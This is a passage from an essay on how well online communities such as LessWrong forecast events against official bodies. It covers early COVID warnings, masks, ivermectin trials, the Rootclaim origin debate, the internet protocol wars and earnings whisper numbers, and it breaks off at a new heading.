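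Dai argued that this showed the market had been badly wrong. An option costs roughly what traders expect it to be worth later. On 10 February, traders must therefore have thought there was less than a one in eight chance of things getting as bad as they were at the end of the month, when the options were worth eight times what Dai had paid. If they had thought the chance was higher, the options should have cost more. Dai took this as the end of the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information.

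Yarrow replied that a chance of about 12 percent was not an unreasonable guess for 10 February. One outcome probably can't settle whether that guess was right, since unlikely things happen and people who lost money on similar options had little reason to post about it. Dai conceded much of this and attributed a significant part of the gains to luck. Options had been unusually cheap, Russia and Saudi Arabia fell out over oil production, and Dai had not foreseen how badly the CDC would handle its test kits. Dai's father was born in Wuhan, which may have made the news from there more vivid. Dai later lost about 80 percent of the paper profits when governments stepped in to support the economy, but still made about ten times the original stake.

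Dai traded early, but this was of little use to anyone else at the time, because Dai commented publicly only after prices had begun to fall, and then suggested only that "maybe it's not too late to short the markets". Even people who got the timing right had only a short window. One regular LessWrong reader, who had missed Dai's comment, sold on the Thursday morning after it was posted, bought back the following Monday and gained about 3 percent.

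Eliezer Yudkowsky asked on Twitter on 17 February how markets ought to react to the looming pandemic. An economist writing for Econlib, an economics website, admitted to having been wrong about the virus on 5 February and credited the "rationalists", as many people in and around LessWrong call themselves. A columnist at Morningstar, an investment research company, was sceptical of claims that informed people had known by mid-February that lockdowns were coming, joking that none of those people seemed to own shares.

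The traders may have had good reasons to wait. The person who had criticised LessWrong in April 2020 for lagging behind the market checked daily case counts by country a couple of weeks later, in *My stumble on COVID-19*. The first day on which at least three countries other than China each had ten or more new confirmed cases was 21 February. The United States had no more than one or two new cases a day until 29 February. On this view, investors sold as soon as they had firm evidence that the virus was spreading in several countries.

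One commenter objected that investors should have allowed for that possibility earlier, and said the VIX, an index of how much traders expect share prices to swing over the next month, had stayed flat until 20 February. The post's author replied that it had risen noticeably from about 23 January. Another commenter suggested that investors relied too much on the precedents of SARS and Ebola, which authorities had contained. The record doesn't settle whether the market was too calm, but it weakens the idea that anyone who could do arithmetic would have sold in early February.

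### "Seeing the Smoke"

Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke" on his blog, Putanumonit, on 27 February, and it appeared on LessWrong the next day. The title refers to a 1960s experiment in which people alone in a room left quickly when smoke began to fill it, but usually stayed if two other people seemed unconcerned. Falkovich argued that people were responding to COVID in the same way, and that they had read the news but were waiting for others to show that it was acceptable to prepare.

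He offered to be the first to stand up. He told readers to stock up on food, soap and medicine, and to decide in advance what would make them change their routines. He estimated that a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes would cost about $100. He admitted that he was no expert on viruses and had no special information, and he did not give a probability of a pandemic. After seeing Yudkowsky's question of 17 February, he had also sold 10 percent of his shares, his first active trade in ten years.

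Some readers found the essay useful. One in Australia wrote that it was what first made them take the virus seriously, and that they filled their pantry well before most of the country. Another called preparation "obviously correct" and added that people who prepared would very likely look foolish in six months.

Falkovich also claimed that the press had mocked the danger, and parts of it had. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* quotes a Vox tweet that asked whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." But a LessWrong member who later reviewed Falkovich's essay found a more mixed picture in the New York Times, which ran 85 articles mentioning the virus in the first week of February. The reviewer thought only two mattered much in retrospect, the one in which experts expected a pandemic and one about whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. By the week Falkovich's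 essay came out, the paper was writing regularly about a coming pandemic and possible school closures.

The reviewer concluded that Falkovich had been roughly in step with the Times, and described the essay as less like seeing smoke than "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke". The essay was valuable because it told a particular group of readers to act when many of them had the facts and were doing nothing. The review also shows why the facts were easy to miss: a reader of the Times in early February would have had to pick the two useful articles out of 85, and even those quoted experts who contradicted each other.

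The strongest claim for the essay's influence came from Dominic Cummings, the British government adviser, who credited the rationalist community with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. Yarrow doubts the story. More than two weeks after the essay appeared, 229 scientists were still asking the British government for tougher measures. The government advised people to avoid non-essential contact on 16 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March, after many mainstream experts had demanded one. Another commenter pointed out that Cummings happened to read rationalist blogs and probably didn't read the forums where survivalists discussed the virus, so only the bloggers could get the credit. Even if Cummings is right about what persuaded him, his account shows that he read the essay and found it persuasive, not that the essay was early.

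### Did LessWrong lead?

By 20 February, LessWrong and its sister forum had published six posts about the virus. They included a thread for people who wanted to prepare, notes on washing hands, a question about lasting disability among survivors and a request to help Metaculus with its forecasts. One commenter on *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* thought that only Barnett's post was a real alarm. Posts became almost daily from 20 February and increased to four or five a day after 27 February. The April 2020 audit concluded that the site had lagged behind the stock market by about a week.

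That figure depends on when the crash began. The audit dated it to 20 February, but a commenter noted that the first notable fall came on the 24th, which would shorten the lag to three days. The audit's first version also missed three early posts, and it dated the preparation thread to 20 January, eight days too early.

A more serious objection is that the number of posts measures excitement rather than information. If someone had posted a perfect guide to surviving the pandemic on 11 February, the surge in posts would still have come later, when everyone else became interested. Other commenters recalled that members had prepared early but discussed it in private. The audit's author replied that this wouldn't explain such a sudden jump, and thought it more likely that most members had not seen how serious the virus was. He admitted that LessWrong's readers had been waiting for other people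 to tell them.

Yarrow cited a LessWrong thread from 25 February, in which someone asked when the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that teaches reasoning, should cancel a workshop. The top answer cited CDC guidance and advised waiting until authorities confirmed spread in the United States and started to announce measures such as school closures. San Francisco declared an emergency the same day. In this case the forum was following official advice on a question that affected its own members' health.

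Ordinary people were worried too. In a Morning Consult poll of 24–26 January, 37 percent of Americans were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. An Ipsos poll of Canadians a day or so later found that 49 percent saw the virus as a threat to the world, 30 percent as a threat to Canada and 16 percent as a threat to themselves and their families. Some North American shops sold out of face masks that month.

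These polls are weaker evidence than they look. As Yarrow acknowledged, Americans in the same poll also expressed surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika, though less than about COVID. People who say they are worried about every new virus will eventually be right about one. The polls still show that concern alone didn't set LessWrong members apart, though nobody polled the members themselves.

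Several readers defended the forum. One in Massachusetts recalled being sure, weeks before friends and colleagues, that daily life was about to change, and argued that LessWrong deserved credit for doing far better than the general public, even if it did no better than many virologists. Another complained that Yarrow had picked out one alarmed newspaper article from a month that also contained many calm ones. A third thought the community's real strength was its willingness to act on small probabilities, and cited Dai's trade as evidence. Someone who worked in a hospital emergency department in Australia made a more modest claim, that LessWrong had consistently predicted the hospital management's policies two or three days ahead. While a manager was still telling staff just to calm people down if asked, this person had already read on LessWrong that people should stock up.

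Yarrow agreed that the forum was at most a few days, or perhaps a week, behind and that this didn't matter much, but argued that members had no good evidence for having been early. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, whose regular COVID posts later became an important source for LessWrong readers, started them on 2 March and wrote on 17 March that he hadn't expected things to be so bad.

Gregory Lewis, whose case for deferring to experts came up in the previous section, knew both the effective altruism community and the experts well. In a podcast interview in April 2020, he said that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts. But the quality of their later discussion exasperated him. He said people were working out for themselves, with errors, what they could have read in any epidemiology textbook. Many had attacked the British government for not trying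 to suppress the virus, and he thought they were right only "in the way that stopped clocks are right", because they hadn't considered the difficulties.

Fisher, Barnett and Dai all saw the danger at least two weeks before the CDC told Americans to prepare. LessWrong as a whole was not early, and most of its members apparently did not act on the early warnings. A reader who relied on the forum's most prominent posts would have been warned three days after the CDC's announcement.

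### Experts and their critics

Barak's post, *Experts shmexperts*, responded to the columnist Ross Douthat, who had written in the New York Times that until mid-March people were better off trusting anonymous alarmists on Twitter than public health officials. Douthat had cited Aaronson, whose post about armchair epidemiology was partly an apology to a friend he hadn't warned. Barak compared tweets from 1 January to 14 February by Imperial College's institute for disease modelling, which he chose as the expert, and Robin Hanson, whom he chose as the critic. He also checked whether Douthat had followed his own advice.

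Imperial tweeted several times about the virus before 20 January, when China confirmed that it spread between people. Barak found nothing from Hanson or Douthat in that period. In late January, Imperial published its estimate of 2.6 infections per case, while Hanson praised China's response and Douthat wrote that America's problem was "decadence" rather than crisis. In early February, Imperial estimated the death rate. Hanson correctly predicted that the virus would spread widely and discussed the social consequences, but Barak thinks he had not yet offered any information that people couldn't get from the experts. On 14 February, Hanson proposed deliberately infecting volunteers under controlled conditions, which went against expert opinion. Douthat still hadn't tweeted about the virus by then.

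A commenter objected that the writer Nassim Taleb had warned of a pandemic around 5 January. Barak searched Taleb's tweets up to 24 January and found no such warning. He did find a paper by Taleb dated 26 January, but thought it had so little detail that it could have been about SARS or any other infectious disease.

Barak's comparison has limits. He had planned to look at several people on each side, but admitted that he stopped at one institute out of laziness. That institute, Imperial, was also an unusually favourable example for the experts, since it specialises in epidemic modelling. And he stopped on 14 February, although Douthat's claim ran to mid-March and the worst official failures came later. But the comparison does counter the argument that all the experts missed the danger. Experts had also described the general danger before the pandemic. In 2019 Anthony Fauci, then head of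 the American institute for infectious diseases, said that he worried most about a new respiratory virus that could spread before people were sick enough to stay in bed.

### Forecasts and official advice

Much of the disagreement about COVID comes from treating "the experts" as one group. Epidemiologists published worrying estimates in January, while many officials told the public little or reassured it. The CDC gave its blunt warning on 25 February, a month after Imperial's estimate. On 6 March, President Trump said the virus "came out of nowhere". Barak noted that the US government already had a 69-page plan for the early stages of a pandemic but did not follow it.

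An online community can therefore beat official advice without forecasting better than specialists, if its members read the specialists' papers, as Barnett did in January, and officials are slow to act on them. This is useful, but it takes skill in choosing and passing on information rather than in forecasting.

Officials had some reason to be slow. Commenters in the *Open & Welcome Thread* recalled that critics had blamed the WHO for overreacting to swine flu in 2009, and suggested that the WHO had learned the wrong lesson. The WHO did declare an emergency over COVID on 30 January, well before most forum members were worried, but declaring an emergency is different from telling people what to do. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, declared a local health emergency on 10 February, while the state of California waited until 4 March. The forums' lead over officials can therefore vary widely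 depending on which official body is used for comparison.

### What the record cannot show

Everyone who looked for early warnings did so after the pandemic had arrived, so they looked for people who had been right. Nobody has scored all the LessWrong members and epidemiologists who commented in January. None of these audits covered how the LessWrong community reacted to earlier outbreaks, such as Ebola in 2014 or Zika in 2016. Its warning about COVID would be much less impressive if members had sounded similar alarms each time, and more impressive if they had stayed calm.

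The public record also leaves out people who were worried but did not say so publicly. One LessWrong member prepared early and alarmed a friend, who then helped others, but the member posted no warning because anyone could draw the same conclusion from public information. Such people may have been just as common among doctors or shop assistants, whose private worries are even harder to find.

Forecasts that weren't written down at the time are hard to evaluate later. The LessWrong post *Lessons from covid predictions* describes a prediction from around January 2020 as a vague claim. A commenter asked exactly when it was made, because a 30 percent chance of a pandemic would have been too high at the start of January and too low at the end. The author thought the estimate had stayed about the same all month but hadn't written it down.

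Even written warnings can mislead. One commenter in the February thread wrote that it was "plausible" that 60 to 160 million people would die within about a year. When others objected, the commenter explained that this meant a 10 percent chance of more than 50 million deaths, then lowered the estimate to 5 percent after more research. Depending on which comment someone quotes, the same person can seem to have boldly predicted a catastrophe or cautiously estimated that one was unlikely.

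## Online claims about COVID masks, treatments and origins

During the pandemic, online communities also contradicted official bodies on whether people should wear masks, whether a cheap drug cured COVID, when the epidemic would end and where the virus came from. These specific claims are easier to check than a general warning, and later research has settled many of them.

### The case against the CDC

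On 7 March 2020 two LessWrong members published *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, a list of statements and actions by the American health agency that they considered misleading.

The CDC had told people that goods shipped from China posed very little risk because coronaviruses survive poorly on surfaces. The writers objected that such viruses could survive for days. They were right about survival, which Kraay, Hayashi and colleagues (2021) put at up to 28 days for the COVID virus. But virus that a laboratory can find on cardboard seldom infects the person who opens the box. In April 2021 the CDC put the risk at less than 1 in 10,000 for each contact with a contaminated surface, according to KTVU's *CDC* (2021). At that upper limit, someone who touched ten parcels a week for a year would have about a 5 percent chance of infection if every parcel carried the virus, and about a 0.05 percent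 chance if one in a hundred did. The CDC's advice was sound, though it gave a bad reason for it, and the writers reached a worse conclusion despite having better facts.

The claim that the agency was underestimating spread inside the United States held up much better. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (Schuchat, 2020) reported that doctors had diagnosed only 14 cases in the country by 23 February, not counting people brought home from affected areas abroad. Twelve were travellers from China and two were household contacts of known patients. But official screening was aimed at travellers, so it could hardly have found anyone else. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford et al., 2020) dates the virus's arrival in the state to late January or early February, based on the genomes of virus samples. An earlier draft estimated that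 the virus had circulated around Seattle for four to six weeks before 28 February, when a test first found it in a local person who had not travelled. The epidemic model in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* suggests that surveillance in Europe and the United States had detected only 1% to 4% of infections by early March.

Some evidence favours the agency. Jorden, Rudman and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*, concluded that there was little spread in January and February, so the epidemic the CDC missed was still small. The agency had also warned on 25 February, 11 days before the post appeared, that wider spread was coming.

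The complaint about faulty test kits was correct. The CDC's test looked for three stretches of the virus's genes, called N1, N2 and N3, and state laboratories found that the N3 part, and sometimes N1, gave a positive signal when no virus was present. An internal investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, traced the N1 problem to contamination in a CDC research laboratory. The N3 problem came from a design flaw that let two of the test's ingredients stick together and produce a signal. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, also found weaknesses in how the CDC developed tests, but noted that the agency had a working kit within two months of China publishing the virus's genome.

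Other laboratories could have filled the gap, but they needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not relax its rule until 29 February. Researchers on a flu study in Seattle found the first local case there by testing samples without approval. The post's complaint about these limits was justified, but the FDA set the rule, so the complaint has little bearing on whether readers should believe the CDC.

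Later evidence mostly contradicted the writers' doubts about recovered patients. Early in 2020 some people tested positive again after leaving hospital, which raised fears that they were still infectious. South Korea's disease agency studied 285 such people that spring, traced 790 of their contacts and found no one they had clearly infected. Laboratories could not grow live virus from their samples either. People with very weak immune systems are an exception and can stay infectious for months.

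The critics were ahead of the authorities on masks. Officials were telling healthy Americans not to wear masks while insisting that hospital staff needed them. The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April, 27 days after the post, and the WHO followed on 5 June. Later trials suggest that masks help, though probably less than many online supporters expected. In a Danish trial, 1.8 percent of people told to wear masks caught the virus, against 2.1 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh raised mask wearing from 13 to 42 percent in the villages that received masks and encouragement, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. The effect on each new wearer was presumably larger, since most people in those villages still didn't wear masks.

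The faulty kits and the testing rules had already been in the news, so those two charges showed no foresight. The critics were broadly right about two of the other four claims, which were disputed (community spread and masks), and wrong about two (packages and recovered patients). Four claims are far too few to measure anyone's skill. Readers who followed the advice still probably did well, since wearing a mask and wiping parcels took little money or time.

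### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap drug that doctors have long used against parasitic worms. In April 2020 Australian researchers reported that it stopped the coronavirus multiplying in laboratory cells, though at a concentration far above what a normal dose produces in the blood. Small trials followed in countries such as Egypt, Bangladesh, Iran and India, and many reported large benefits.

Online campaigners combined these results. The Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance, a group of doctors who published their own treatment plans online, began recommending the drug in late 2020. That December its president, Pierre Kory, told a US Senate committee that mountains of data supported it. Anonymous volunteers ran a website that combined dozens of studies into one chart. In June 2021 a review by researchers including prominent campaigners for the drug pooled 15 trials with 2,438 patients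 and reported 62 percent fewer deaths among those who took it.

Pooling small trials is standard and works well if the trials are honest and well run, but one fraudulent trial with an enormous effect can distort the pooled result. An Egyptian trial of ivermectin led by Ahmed Elgazzar had reported about 90 percent fewer deaths. In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, found copied text in the paper and patients in its data who had died before the trial began. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it. Reviewers who had pooled the trials answered that the others still showed about half as many deaths, but other volunteers then found impossible numbers in several of those trials. Andrew Hill, a researcher in Liverpool whose own pooled analysis had found 56 percent fewer deaths, removed the suspect trials and no longer found a clear benefit. Unpaid people online did much to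 expose these flaws, though others like them had helped build the case for ivermectin.

Larger randomised trials of ivermectin began reporting results in early 2022. I-TECH ran in Malaysia, TOGETHER in Brazil, and ACTIV-6, which tested two doses, in the United States.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With ivermectin | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-TECH (2022) | 490 | Became severely ill | 21.6% | 17.3% |
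| TOGETHER (2022) | 1,358 | Went to hospital or spent over six hours in emergency care | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6 (2022) | 1,591 | Median time to recover | 12 days | 13 days |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose (2023) | 1,206 | Median time to recover | 11 days | 11 days |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In TOGETHER, 21 patients died in the ivermectin group and 24 in the placebo group. If ivermectin had prevented 62 percent of deaths, there should have been about 9 deaths in the ivermectin group.

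Supporters replied that the doses were too small, that treatment started too late, that Brazilians in the placebo group could buy ivermectin for themselves, and that the organisers had conflicts of interest. The second ACTIV-6 trial gave three times as much of the drug in total and found no benefit. The complaint about doses also undermined the supporters' own case, since many of the small trials they relied on had used a single, lower dose. Brazilian patients who started treatment within three days of their first symptoms did no better than those on placebo.

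There is more support for ivermectin in two other trials. In I-TECH, 3 patients died with ivermectin and 10 without it, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. In Britain's PRINCIPLE trial, which gave the drug to more than 2,000 people, those who took it reported recovering about two days sooner. But they knew what they were taking, which can affect how people report their symptoms, and they were no less likely to go to hospital or die.

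Some of the small ivermectin trials may have been honest but misleading. Scott Alexander, who reviewed them one by one on his blog in November 2021, thought worms could explain part of the benefit. Doctors often treat severe COVID with steroids, which can let a common intestinal worm, Strongyloides, multiply until it kills the patient. Ivermectin kills the worm. The physician Avi Bitterman tested the idea in 2022 by grouping the trials by how common the worm was locally. Where it was common, patients on ivermectin died about a quarter as often as patients in the control groups. Elsewhere he found no clear difference. There were few trials, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

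### Forecasts that the epidemic was nearly over

Some critics thought the authorities were exaggerating the danger. Most of these critics had academic credentials but no official mandate, and their forecasts reached a large audience through websites and social media.

| Date (2020) | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Richard Epstein, a law professor, expects about 500 American deaths and later says he meant 5,000 | Deaths passed 500 in about a week and 5,000 in early April |
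| 21 May | Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist, says the British epidemic is on its way out | More than 80,000 further British deaths by the following spring |
| 25 July | Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, expects the American epidemic to end in four weeks with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths | Deaths passed 170,000 in mid-August and a million in 2022 |
| 16 October | Michael Yeadon, a former Pfizer scientist, writes on the blog Lockdown Sceptics that the British pandemic is effectively over | More than 1,000 deaths a day in January 2021 |

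Levitt's early success was misleading. In February he predicted that China would have about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths, and by mid-March the official totals matched almost exactly. He had noticed that the daily growth rate was falling steadily and extrapolated the decline. This method works for a single wave that strict controls are ending, but it can't predict a new wave after people start meeting again.

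Anyone could have checked Gupta's estimate at the time. She thought the virus killed fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it infected, and perhaps closer to 1 in 10,000. Britain had already recorded about 36,000 deaths among 67 million people. At 1 in 10,000, infecting the entire population would have caused 6,700 deaths. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 to produce 36,000 deaths, more than half the country must already have had the virus, but antibody surveys that month found signs of infection in about 7 percent of people.

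These forecasters and the LessWrong members who urged people to prepare all contradicted official opinion, and both groups could point to real official mistakes. A reader in the spring of 2020 who knew only that the authorities were unreliable would not have known which group to believe.

### The Rootclaim debate

The origin of the virus is still disputed. One account is that it passed to people from an animal (zoonosis), probably at the Huanan market in Wuhan. The other is that it escaped from a laboratory, most likely the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Online writers argued for a leak in 2020, when many virologists and newspapers dismissed the idea.

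In *Practically-A-Book Review*, Alexander describes a debate held to settle a bet on COVID's origin, which he watched for 15 hours. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of disputed claims by assigning a number to each piece of evidence. Rootclaim had concluded that a lab leak was more likely than a natural origin, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who became interested in the subject after a relative was convinced of a leak, accepted, although the sum was a large part of his savings. They jointly chose two judges: Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the first cases, the virus's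 genes and how to weigh the evidence. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place in the second.

Miller's main evidence came from the market. The first five confirmed patients were vendors there, and half of the first 40 were vendors or had other links to it. Positive samples clustered near stalls selling wildlife, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Wilf replied that doctors had looked for patients with links to the market, and that a crowded, badly ventilated building would make a small, hidden outbreak visible. Miller answered that doctors began that search only on 30 December, after the earliest cases. He also argued that the virus couldn't have spread unseen for long, because cases doubled about every 3.5 days. An outbreak that started four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times, making it 256 times larger.

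Deigin's best evidence was the virus's furin cleavage site, a stretch of 12 genetic letters that helps it enter human cells. None of the virus's roughly 1,500 known close relatives has one, and in 2018 the Wuhan institute had joined American colleagues in a grant proposal to add such sites to coronaviruses. Miller pointed out that the funder had rejected the proposal, that the American partners were to do the engineering, and that the institute had no known virus close enough to turn into this one. The site was also an odd design that experts at the time would have expected to work badly. Deigin said that laboratories often have unpublished samples. That is true, but whether the institute had a suitable one is hard to test while China withholds the records.

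Both judges decided for Miller. He had estimated beforehand that each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing with him, which made the chance of losing both 4 percent if their errors were unrelated. But two judges who watch the same debaters can easily make the same mistake, and if they always agreed, the chance of losing both would have been 20 percent.

In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blamed the way the judges combined the two sides' numbers. Rootclaim's method multiplies the initial odds by how much likelier each piece of evidence is on one account than on the other. Wilf had avoided extreme figures, while Miller had put the chance of a leak first appearing at the market at 1 in 10,000. Wilf complained that when the judges couldn't choose between the two sides' numbers, they ended up with a kind of average, which favoured the more extreme side. For example, if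 one debater says that some evidence favours their account by 10,000 to 1 and the other says it favours neither, a judge who averages the two ratios by multiplying them and taking the square root gets 100 to 1 in favour of the first debater.

Wilf was right that a probability of 1 in 10,000 should allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken, but this probably doesn't explain the verdict. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before making a calculation that he doubted was appropriate, and van Treuren got the same answer from intuition as from calculation. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander added that Miller's most extreme odds had been a joke making fun of the method, and apologised for presenting them as serious.

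Readers who disagreed with the judges asked why nobody had found an infected animal. Alexander replied that the Chinese authorities had the market's animals killed without testing any raccoon dogs, and a commenter noted that scientists never found the animal source of the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, which infected almost 30,000 people. Other readers cited 92 possible COVID patients from before December 2019. The WHO's investigators had picked these out of 76,253 hospital records and rejected all of them after closer review, although they admitted that blood tests done a year later could not rule out infection.

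The verdict didn't establish where the virus came from. A prediction market on the debate opened at 70 percent for the leak side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out, but its traders were predicting how two judges would rule. Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of an animal origin at 75 percent at about the same time, and scientists in a survey of 168 also favoured it overall. The superforecasters listed the debate among the ten sources they found especially interesting, so their figure isn't fully independent of Miller's performance. Alexander moved from about 50 to 90 percent for an animal origin. Many online readers who followed the argument closely therefore ended up closer to the view of the scientists they had doubted.

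Official bodies still disagree about COVID's origin. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group of 27 experts concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin (WHO, 2025). The WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses had to remain open because China had not shared the early genetic sequences or details of the laboratories' work. The WHO had not seen other governments' intelligence reports either (CIDRAP, *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*). In 2026, 23 of the group's original members repeated in *Nature* that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin (*COVID’s origins*).

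The US government takes the opposite view. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence went further in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, accusing Anthony Fauci of funding the research that caused the pandemic. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026) points out that the science is far less settled than that headline suggests. Since official bodies contradict one another, neither side in the online argument can now count as the dissenters.

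### Criticism from inside the community

Some rationalists and effective altruists who had worked on epidemic forecasting later listed their own communities' failures. Because nobody knew in February 2020 how the virus spread, they thought the precautions people took that month were mostly sensible, even those that proved unnecessary, such as quarantining parcels and putting copper tape on surfaces.

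Many members remained too cautious as the evidence improved. Through 2021 they were slow to respond to better estimates of the death rate, lasting illness and airborne spread. Some avoided fairly safe outdoor activities even after full vaccination, although they accepted comparable risks elsewhere. This impression comes from anecdotes, not a survey, but excessive caution would be a natural failing for a community that had gained its reputation by worrying early.

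The same critics thought the community had achieved little in American policy, given its members' personal connections to public health bodies. They credited the spread of home-made masks beyond the Czech Republic to a campaign by the writer Petr Ludwig, who had developed his ideas about clear thinking independently of LessWrong.

They also described a habit they called inverse gullibility. Discounting official announcements had served many members well in 2020, but some went on to ignore sound evidence because an agency had published it, or even took an official statement as a reason to believe the opposite. The FDA's summaries of COVID research, for example, were often good even when its policy advice was poor, and people dismissed both. Believing the opposite of what an agency says makes sense only if its yes-or-no statements are wrong more than half the time, and nobody had shown that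 of the FDA or the CDC.

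## Early internet cases: network standards, stock message boards and the year 2000 bug

One of the first big disputes between online communities and official bodies was about protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data. In the 1970s each large computer maker had its own protocols, and machines from different companies often couldn't communicate. Around 1978 a group of industry representatives began work on a comprehensive set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. Russell (2013) writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* that if everything had gone to plan, the internet as we know it would never have appeared.

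### Network standards

OSI had strong official support. Delegates from national standards organisations drafted each part in committee and voted on it, which took years. From 1990 the American government told its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new network equipment. Companies prepared for it too, and according to the Computer History Museum, the computer maker DEC moved its popular network system to OSI in 1987.

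The rival was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that the internet still uses. The US Defense Department had paid for its development and switched its own research network to it in 1983. From 1986 the engineers who looked after TCP/IP met as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which did most of its work on mailing lists that anyone could join. Instead of holding votes, the chair of each group judged whether most people agreed. A proposal could advance only after separately written programs based on it had worked together. Fidelman (2011), in *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet*, contrasted this process with the usual method, in which a committee writes a standard, publishes it and fixes it in later revisions.

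Russell argues that OSI was in some ways a more open project than the internet. Its designers had to satisfy many countries and companies, while the internet's designers had a single customer, the Defense Department. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a 2026 message in which Andrew Sullivan summarised the argument. On this view, TCP/IP's designers moved faster partly because they had fewer people to please.

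The two approaches came into conflict in 1992, when the internet was running short of addresses. The Internet Architecture Board, a small group of senior engineers, chose CLNP, a protocol from the OSI family, to replace part of TCP/IP. Many IETF members were furious that the board had decided for them. David Clark, one of the internet's chief designers, gave them a talk that summer, and *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (Russell, 2014) quotes his slides. Clark called OSI yesterday's "standards elephant" and said that today's was "right here", meaning the IETF itself. He stated the engineers' creed as "rough consensus and running code". The board's choice was dropped, and the encyclopedia article *Protocol Wars* dates TCP/IP's final victory to the mid-1990s.

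The engineers were clearly right about which system worked better, but forecasts by them that OSI would disappear are hard to find. In December 1991, Clark and four colleagues published their assumptions about the next five to ten years of networking, the first being that TCP/IP and OSI would coexist for a long time. Dave Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group in 1992, recalls in *OSI* (2013) that CLNP had a reasonable chance of being the engineers' own choice until the board's early decision brought their resentment to a head.

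TCP/IP's developers seem to have produced its success more than they predicted it. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, gives much of the credit to TCP/IP's head start, because people join a network to reach other people. A network of 1,000 computers contains 499,500 possible pairs, while one of 100 contains only 4,950. A tenfold lead in size is therefore about a hundredfold lead in possible connections, and every newcomer to the larger network widens it. A 1985 prediction that OSI would fail, made by someone with no part in either project, would be better evidence of foresight. An outsider guessing the winner in 1990 would probably have done better by counting working installations than government endorsements.

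### Whisper numbers

Company profits are a cleaner test of forecasting, because posters on a message board can't raise them by building something. Every quarter, analysts at banks and brokers forecast companies' earnings per share, and data firms such as First Call publish the average. In the mid-1990s, unofficial forecasts known as whispers also began to appear on websites and bulletin boards.

Bagnoli et al. (1999), in *Whisper forecasts of quarterly earnings per share*, compared 943 whispers with about 3,500 analysts' forecasts for the same 127 companies between January 1995 and May 1997. According to the magazine CFO, analysts' forecasts were on average about 6.1 percent below actual earnings, while whispers were 4.9 percent above. Hardin (1998) reported in *Whisperers Shout on Wall Street* that people who traded on whispers in this sample would also have made significant gains in the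 five trading days before the results came out.

However, the whispers had a large advantage in timing. Analysts often published in the first week of a quarter and seldom revised their figures, while whispers appeared a week or two before the quarter ended, according to Purdue News' *Study* (1998). By then a company's sales for the quarter were mostly complete, and the researchers named this as a possible reason for the whispers' accuracy. The whispers' lead of about one percentage point is small given the ten extra weeks of news available by then.

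Nobody knew where the online whispers came from, either. On Wall Street, a whisper was originally the figure that analysts gave privately to favoured clients. One analyst told CFO magazine that the whisper was "what you think will really happen", and that the official estimate would stay the same. Analysts had reason to publish low numbers, since companies like to beat expectations. Some of the online whispers may therefore have been analysts' honest forecasts that had leaked. If so, the study measured the gap between what professionals believed and what they published, and provides little evidence about amateurs.

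Later researchers did not find the same advantage. The original study's sample was small and full of technology companies. Brown and Fernando (2011), in *Whisper forecasts of earnings per share*, used a broader sample and found that analysts were more accurate than whispers. Dewally (2008), in *The Informational Value of Earnings Whispers*, found that whispers were unbiased but no more accurate than the analysts' consensus. Brown and Fernando did find that whispers contained some information that analysts' forecasts lacked, so combining the two could have produced better forecasts than relying on analysts alone. Share prices already reflected that information, though, so traders had little to gain from it.

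The method of collecting whispers was also crude. In April 2000 the site WhisperNumber.com used a computer to search thousands of forum messages for phrases such as "my estimate is", and employees read the ones it saved. The site discarded guesses far from the rest and averaged what remained. For the chipmaker AMD it had 72 whispers, averaging 64 cents a share, while analysts expected 46 cents. AMD earned $1.15. The site's co-founder complained that it had excluded the high guesses under its own rules, and that including them would have raised the average to nearly 90 cents. He didn't mention the many absurd guesses about other companies that the same rules presumably removed.

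### Stock message boards

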